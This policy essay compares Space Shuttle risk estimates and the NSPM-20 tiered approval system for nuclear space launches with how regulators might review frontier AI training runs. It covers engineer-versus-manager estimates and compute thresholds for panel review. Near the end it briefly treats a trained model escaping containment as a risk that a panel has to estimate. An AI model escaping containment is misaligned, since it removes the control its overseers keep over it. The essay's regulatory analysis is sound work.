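If the analysts are right, the Shuttle was most dangerous when NASA knew least about it. This is worrying for frontier AI because each training run may produce a system with new ways to fail. The Shuttle's history also shows that a short run of successes proves little. A developer whose first 24 models caused no disaster could still face a risk of several percent with the next one.

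Feynman suggested two reasons for the managers' low estimates. They may have wanted to reassure the government so that it would keep funding NASA, or they may have sincerely believed their estimates because they weren't hearing what their engineers thought. Hindsight may have made the engineers more pessimistic, but the manager in Feynman's exercise also gave his answer after the accident.

A person's judgment can change with their role. The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at the company that made the booster rockets warned that cold weather might stop the rubber seals from working. Their vice-president for engineering at first supported a delay, but he agreed to the launch after a senior colleague told him to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The seals failed during the launch the next morning.

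A regulator that asks an AI company for its official estimate could therefore get a figure that the company's own engineers don't believe. The regulator should question engineers separately from managers, have them write their answers before they talk to each other, and look into any large gap. This won't remove the biases that people at the same company share. Shuttle engineers, unlike AI engineers, had a record of similar failures to consult. Feynman cites a count of 121 failures in nearly 2,900 solid-rocket flights, or about 1 in 25. An official judged from this record that special care might reduce the rate to 1 in 100.

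### Launching plutonium

The managers' optimism also entered a nuclear safety analysis. NASA planned to launch space probes on the Shuttle that generated electricity from the heat of plutonium. In a 1985 document for the safety analysis of such missions, NASA argued that because the Shuttle carried people, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman quoted this passage with some bafflement, because carrying people does not make a rocket reliable.

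A 1977 presidential directive required special approval for launches carrying large amounts of nuclear material. For each such mission, the government set up an Interagency Nuclear Safety Review Panel to examine the safety analysis and write its own evaluation. The panel was independent of the mission team, but some of its members came from NASA and the Department of Energy, which supplied the plutonium generators.

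The panel's best-known case was Cassini, a probe that NASA launched to Saturn in October 1997 with about 33 kilograms of plutonium dioxide. Protesters feared a launch accident, or a crash when the probe swung past the Earth two years later to gain speed. NASA planned the route to keep the chance of an accidental re-entry during that flyby below one in a million. The panel reported on the risks but couldn't approve or forbid the launch. The White House made that decision, and its science adviser approved the launch twelve days before lift-off. Cassini passed the Earth safely, but it almost certainly would have even if the true risk had been 1 in 1,000.

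*Launch of Spacecraft Containing Space Nuclear Systems* (NSPM-20), an August 2019 White House memorandum, introduced a system in which probabilities help determine who reviews and approves a launch. It measures harm by the radiation dose, in rem, that an accident could give any member of the public. The average American receives about 0.6 rem a year from all sources, and American radiation workers are allowed up to 5.

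| Dose to any member of the public | Probability should not exceed | Probability that sends the launch to a higher tier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 to 5 rem | 1 in 100 | None |
| 5 to 25 rem | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million (Tier II) |
| More than 25 rem | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million (Tier III) |

The head of the sponsoring agency can approve a government launch in Tier I. In Tier II, the same official must first consider a report from a standing Interagency Nuclear Safety Review Board. Tier III also requires the President's authorisation, which the director of the White House science office can give for non-military missions. The Secretary of Transportation licenses commercial launches in every tier.

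A high probability therefore doesn't automatically stop a launch. If a mission has a 1 in 200,000 chance of giving someone more than 25 rem, it meets the safety guideline but still needs White House authorisation. At 1 in 50,000 it misses the guideline, but the President could still approve it, because under the memorandum officials only have to "seek to ensure" that missions meet the guidelines. An AI regulator could similarly use a panel's probability to decide who must approve a run. The probability can be less precise for this purpose than for refusing a run, although an error can still send a dangerous run to the wrong official.

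Clayton (2024), in *A Methodology and Demonstration for Preliminary Tier Determination Analyses*, calculates the probability of a dose by multiplying three terms, starting with the probability of a launch accident. Suppose 1 launch in 50 has an accident, 1 accident in 100 releases plutonium that people could breathe in, and 1 release in 1,000 gives someone more than 25 rem. The probability of such a dose is then 1 in 5 million, so the President doesn't have to be involved. If 1 release in 100 gives someone that dose instead, the probability is 1 in 500,000 and the launch moves to Tier III.

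If the probability of an accident were the Shuttle managers' 1 in 100,000, a launch would stay out of Tier III as long as fewer than one accident in ten gave anyone such a dose. An optimistic estimate from the organisation that wants to launch can therefore reduce the scrutiny the launch receives.

The memorandum limits this problem by also using criteria that don't depend on anyone's estimate of the risk. A launch is in Tier II or above if it carries more than 100,000 times a reference quantity from the international rules for transporting radioactive material. Cassini carried more than a hundred times that amount. Launches with nuclear reactors start in Tier II, or in Tier III if the reactor uses anything other than low-enriched uranium. An AI law could similarly send every training run above a certain amount of computation to a panel, then use the panel's probability to decide whether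 the run needs higher-level review. A developer couldn't avoid the panel by submitting a low estimate.

Two features would be less suitable for AI. The first is that the review board checks the sponsor's analysis for gaps but, under the memorandum, is "not tasked with repeating or conducting its own analysis". This saves time, and the board can start early enough for the sponsor to fix any gaps. But as the rival earthquake studies showed, a second estimate can reveal a disagreement that a review of the first might miss. An AI regulator should commission its own estimate, at least for the most dangerous runs.

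The tiers also don't depend on how many people an accident would harm. A 1 in 500,000 chance of giving one person 30 rem puts a launch in the same tier as an equal chance of giving that dose to 10,000 people. The safety report has to state the number of people who might receive more than 5 rem, so the official deciding will see it, but the number doesn't affect the approval route. For AI, where a disaster could kill a thousand people or everyone, the approval route should depend on the size of the harm as well as its probability.

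NSPM-20 remains on the Office of Space Commerce's *U.S. Space Policies* page, which also lists a policy from August 2026. Reviewers may soon face harder cases. A White House plan from April 2026 calls for a reactor on the Moon by 2030 and one in orbit by 2031, according to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). The United States has launched only one space reactor, so reviewers will have little flight experience to check their estimates against.

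Experts assessing a launch that carries nuclear fuel will still know much more than a panel judging a training run. Engineers can burn and crash the fuel containers before a launch, and they have learned from real accidents. After a satellite's plutonium generator burned up in the atmosphere in 1964, designers switched to containers meant to survive re-entry. When a launch failed in 1968, crews recovered the plutonium intact from the sea. The amount of plutonium on board is also known before lift-off and can't increase during the flight. A frontier training run is meant to create abilities that the developer doesn't yet have, so the panel has to estimate how dangerous the model will be as well as the chance that it escapes containment.
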